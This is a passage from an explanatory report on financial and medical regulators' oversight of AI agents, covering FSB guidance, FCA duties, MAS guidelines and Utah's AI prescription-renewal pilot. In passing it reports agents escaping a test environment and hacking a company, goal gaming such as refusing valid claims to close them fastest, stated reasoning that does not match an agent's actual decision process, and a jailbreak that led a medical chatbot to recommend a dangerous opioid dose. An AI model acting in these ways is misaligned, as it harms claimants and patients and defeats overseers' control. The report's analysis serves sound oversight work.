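| Human on the loop | The agent settles routine claims, and a handler takes over when its confidence is low |
| AI in the loop | Monitoring software alerts a handler to unusual payments |
| Human in command | Managers choose which claims the agent may settle and set its limits |
| Kill switch | A manager can stop the agent or gradually move its work to handlers |
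| Contestability | A claimant can appeal against the agent's refusal |

These forms can be combined. The FSB gives the approval of a health insurance claim as an example of a decision that might suit a human in the loop, because accuracy may matter more than speed.

For agents that handle money, the FSB suggested human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and a record of every transaction. It also suggested denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person must make each payment. If the insurer adopted this control, a handler would have to release even an €80 payment for a broken window, which would end bounded delegation for payments. The insurer could choose the value threshold instead, since the draft doesn't require firms to adopt every control.

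The draft also says that firms might log an agent's reasoning at each decision point and how it interpreted success, as well as the tools and data it used. This could reveal, for example, that an insurer's agent counted a claim as successfully settled when the claimant had merely stopped replying. But the stated reasoning may not match what produced the decision, as the experiments on planted hints showed, so the insurer should also check what happened to the claimant.

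The FSB wanted firms to examine their reviewers too. A handler who approves everything may not be checking the agent's work, and one who constantly overrides the agent may have found a fault in it. Neither pattern is proof, so the insurer would have to compare a sample of the approvals with an expert's decisions.

### What changed in the final version

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents because of the responses to the draft, growing interest among firms, and the particular risks of agents. Policymakers had become more worried after July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

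The final guidance recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the triggers should be specific conditions based on the application's risks. A general instruction to ask for help with difficult claims would therefore not be enough.

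The insurer's triggers for human review could be a payment above €500, any refusal, any injury, and a mismatch between the repair bill and the amount on the form. In the earlier example, the agent pays about 300 of the day's 1,000 claims within the €500 limit. If the other 700 each met a trigger, reviewing them would take 35 hours of handlers' time a day, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. If a higher limit let the agent pay another 300 claims, review would take only 20 hours, but larger mistaken payments would go out without review. The FSB leaves the insurer to decide where to set the triggers.

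Ordinary code should apply these triggers wherever possible, because an agent that misjudges a claim may also misjudge whether it is unusual enough to refer.

The FSB also dropped a suggestion from the draft that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison has some practical value because an agent, like a new employee, needs its own identity in the computer system, limited access to files, and a manager who checks its work. But it may also lead a firm to expect common sense from the agent. If the insurer told a new handler to reduce the number of open claims, she would know not to refuse valid ones, but an agent might refuse them because that closes the claims fastest.

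The final text warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts. An employee doesn't change in this way when she gets access to another program. If the insurer gave its agent a tool for changing claimants' bank details, for example, the agent could send a correctly calculated payment to a fraudster. The insurer would need to reassess the risks and probably add a trigger, even though the model was the same.

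### The industry's reply

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) represents large banks and other capital markets firms. In its July response to the draft, GFMA (2026) supported most of the practices but asked the FSB not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argued that for low-risk uses, automated controls, alerts and independent tests may work better than manual reviews that add no value. It also objected to the "synthetic employees" comparison and wanted regulators to judge human oversight by whether it works, not by whether a review step formally exists.

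GFMA's members would save money if regulators required fewer reviews, but its argument fits the evidence on human checks. Handlers who review every claim can add more errors than they remove. A test of effectiveness could also be stricter than an approval requirement, because the insurer would have to measure how many errors its handlers catch.

The weak point is who decides which uses are low-risk. The draft repeatedly ties the strength of controls to a use's "materiality" without defining the word, and GFMA thinks each firm is best placed to assess it. The insurer might call a €400 claim immaterial because the sum hardly affects its accounts, but a claimant who can't afford to repair her only window would disagree. GFMA does list the effect on customers as a factor to consider. A regulator could make the insurer's assessment more reliable by asking it to show how it weighed the effect of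 a wrongful refusal on the claimant.

Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made the opposite complaint about the draft. It found the practices comprehensive and clear, but thought that, as a non-binding menu, they were unenforceable and not specific enough. The final guidance is more specific about what triggers approval, but the FSB still can't enforce it. National regulators can, by turning it into rules or asking firms about it during inspections. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected the draft practices to influence supervision.

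GFMA also asked for more attention to agents after they go live, because a committee approving an agent can't know what it will do with the tools and documents it encounters months later. GFMA wants firms to monitor agents continuously and to be able to audit tasks with many steps. For the insurer, this could mean software that pauses all refusals if their number doubles within an hour.

Firms also lack information about the models they use, and neither approval nor monitoring supplies it. GFMA says most language models in finance come from a few providers that don't reveal their training data or testing methods, and that firms may lack the bargaining power to demand more disclosure. The insurer can partly compensate by testing the model on its own claims.

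### Britain relies on existing duties

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no separate rulebook for AI. In January 2026 it launched the Mills Review, an inquiry into the future of AI in retail financial services. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that the review concluded the regulatory framework "remains sound". A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* adds that the two main sets of duties, the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, will not change, though the firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

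The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for parts of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the FCA can penalise her personally if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA's Jessica Rusu said the regulator would apply both the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime to AI agents. The FCA's insurance rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably.

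None of these duties requires a handler to approve each claim. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly refuses every claim from people who report damage by post. The insurer would have broken the rule on fair handling, whether or not a handler had approved the refusals. The executive in charge of claims would need to show that she had taken reasonable steps, such as testing the agent on posted claims and investigating complaints. Requiring handlers to approve the agent's decisions would help her only if she had reason to think it worked.

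This approach preserves accountability well because a known person has to answer for the agent. It is less helpful before something goes wrong, because the insurer can't look up how many tests are enough or how large a payment the agent may make alone. UK Finance (2025), a trade body for banks, complained that it was unclear how much human involvement regulators expected, and that requiring a human in the loop can seem fundamentally at odds with the purpose of agents. Requiring a person to approve every step does conflict with that purpose, but the conflict is much smaller if code refers only certain decisions to a person.

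The FCA has since published *AI in financial services* (2026), dated 19 October and updated on 1 December, which gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI systems. On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

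A company that only supplies software to an insurer generally doesn't need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). If a faulty update makes the insurer's AI agent refuse valid claims, the FCA can act against the insurer but may have little power over the supplier. A&O Shearman reports that the FCA will review the boundary of what it regulates within three to six months of the Mills Review.

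### Singapore and the United States

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover AI agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The firm would apply stronger controls to uses with higher ratings, including controls on testing, human oversight and changes to the system.

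Whether the AI makes the final decision directly affects the reliance rating. The insurer relies on its agent less if the agent only writes notes for a handler than if the same agent pays claims alone. But a firm could underrate its reliance on an advisory system if people almost always follow it, as with SCHUFA's credit scores. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bases its rules mainly on the system's purpose.

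MAS guidelines aren't law, and departing from them isn't an offence, but MAS may consider it when assessing a firm's overall risk. In January 2026, another Singaporean regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in any industry. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access, deciding when a person must approve an action, and monitoring the agent once it is running.

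American banking regulators have said less about agents. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance gives detailed advice that covers the bank's scoring model, but it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies described as novel and rapidly evolving. It therefore gives a bank no advice about an agent that can move money.

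The exclusion doesn't exempt agents from the law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a bank that lets an agent refuse loans must still be able to give applicants specific reasons. The guidance wouldn't apply to the insurer anyway, since American insurers answer mainly to state regulators. Many states have adopted a 2023 model bulletin from the association of state insurance regulators, under which insurers should have a written programme for managing AI.

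The insurer's position would therefore vary by country.

| Source | Legal force | What it means for the insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| FSB's final guidance | Advice | Set specific triggers for human approval and watch riskier claims more closely |
| FCA's rules and the Senior Managers Regime | Binding in the UK | Handle every claim promptly and fairly, with an executive answerable for the claims department |
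| MAS's proposed guidelines | Advice that can affect supervision | List the agent, rate its risk and match the controls to the rating |
| US guidance on model risk | Advice to banks | Nothing, because it covers neither insurers nor agents |

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah regulators have gone further in one narrow area by letting an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state announced the pilot in January 2026 with Doctronic, which offers medical advice through an AI chatbot. Under a 2024 law, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company for a limited time if it accepts certain conditions.

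The system handles only renewals, so a clinician has already chosen the drug. About 190 common medicines for long-term conditions are eligible. The pilot excludes injected drugs and controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers and ADHD stimulants.

A patient first confirms that she is in Utah. The software retrieves her prescription history, shows which of her medicines are eligible and asks the questions a doctor would ask before a renewal, for example about side effects. If her answers raise no concern, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy. If it is uncertain or finds a possible problem, it refers her to a doctor. The service costs her $4.

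Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can renew medicines in that class on its own. The insurer could similarly have handlers approve the first 250 claims of each type, such as window or roof claims, before letting the agent pay that type on its own.

A review of 250 cases gives only limited assurance. If the doctors found no wrong renewals, the true error rate for that class could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence), or about 120 wrong renewals in the next 10,000. A dangerous combination of drugs that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 22% chance of appearing in the first 250 cases. Automation bias may also lead the doctors to miss errors. Continued checks on a random sample would give Utah a better estimate as the sample grew.

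When the pilot started, the main published evidence came from Doctronic itself. The company had compared its system with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases and reported that the treatment plans matched in all but four (99.2%). This is encouraging, but it measures agreement, not whether patients recovered, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a medicine someone has taken for years. Even if the 500 cases were representative, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 2%.

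Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI system, which is meant to hold the system to the same standard as a doctor. An injured patient would still have to prove a claim against the company or someone else involved, but the insurance makes it more likely that there will be money to pay the claim.

John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned that AI without input from physicians poses serious risks to patients and physicians. A doctor renewing a prescription can notice something the patient hasn't mentioned, such as weight loss or confusion. A questionnaire can cover known side effects, but it depends on the patient recognising and reporting them. This objection is weaker where doctors already approve renewals without seeing the patient. The system's renewals would therefore be best compared with the ones doctors now approve.

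Critics also worry about manipulation. The security company Mindgard reported that it had tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into recommending three times the normal dose of the opioid OxyContin. The pilot excludes opioids, so it wouldn't have issued that prescription. The test shows why a fixed list of eligible drugs is safer than an instruction to the model. It also shows why Utah should test whether a patient can manipulate the system into renewing a drug on the list.

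Supporters of the pilot can point out that delaying a renewal is harmful too, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment may have a stroke. The insurer can limit harm to claimants by letting its agent pay but not refuse. Utah can't limit harm to patients in the same way, because a wrong renewal and a wrong referral can both hurt them. A wrong referral is usually easier to correct, provided a doctor is available soon.

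### How much do firms delegate?

The most detailed British figures date from 2024, when the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) notes that 75% of the firms were already using AI. The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most agents, made up 17% of uses. According to Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution*, the next edition of the survey was expected later in 2026.

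In a newer survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were actively adopting agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The 52% includes 29% who were only running pilots and 23% who had gone further. It can't be compared with the 2% from 2024, because the Cambridge survey also counted organisations whose agents only prepare work for a person. Even so, the FSB found in June 2026 that banks were cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing work.

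Customers are cautious too. Research for the Mills Review found that people were most comfortable with AI as an aid, though one in five British adults were open to letting it make decisions for them (reported by Freshfields, 2026).

Neither survey measures what share of decisions AI makes alone. Suppose a bank has 50 AI systems and only one, which blocks suspicious card payments, is fully autonomous. The bank would report that 2% of its uses are autonomous. But if that system makes a million decisions a day and the other 49 contribute to 1,000 each, AI alone makes about 95% of the decisions. Regulators would learn more by asking firms how many final decisions each system makes, how many of those go against the customer, and how often someone later reverses them.
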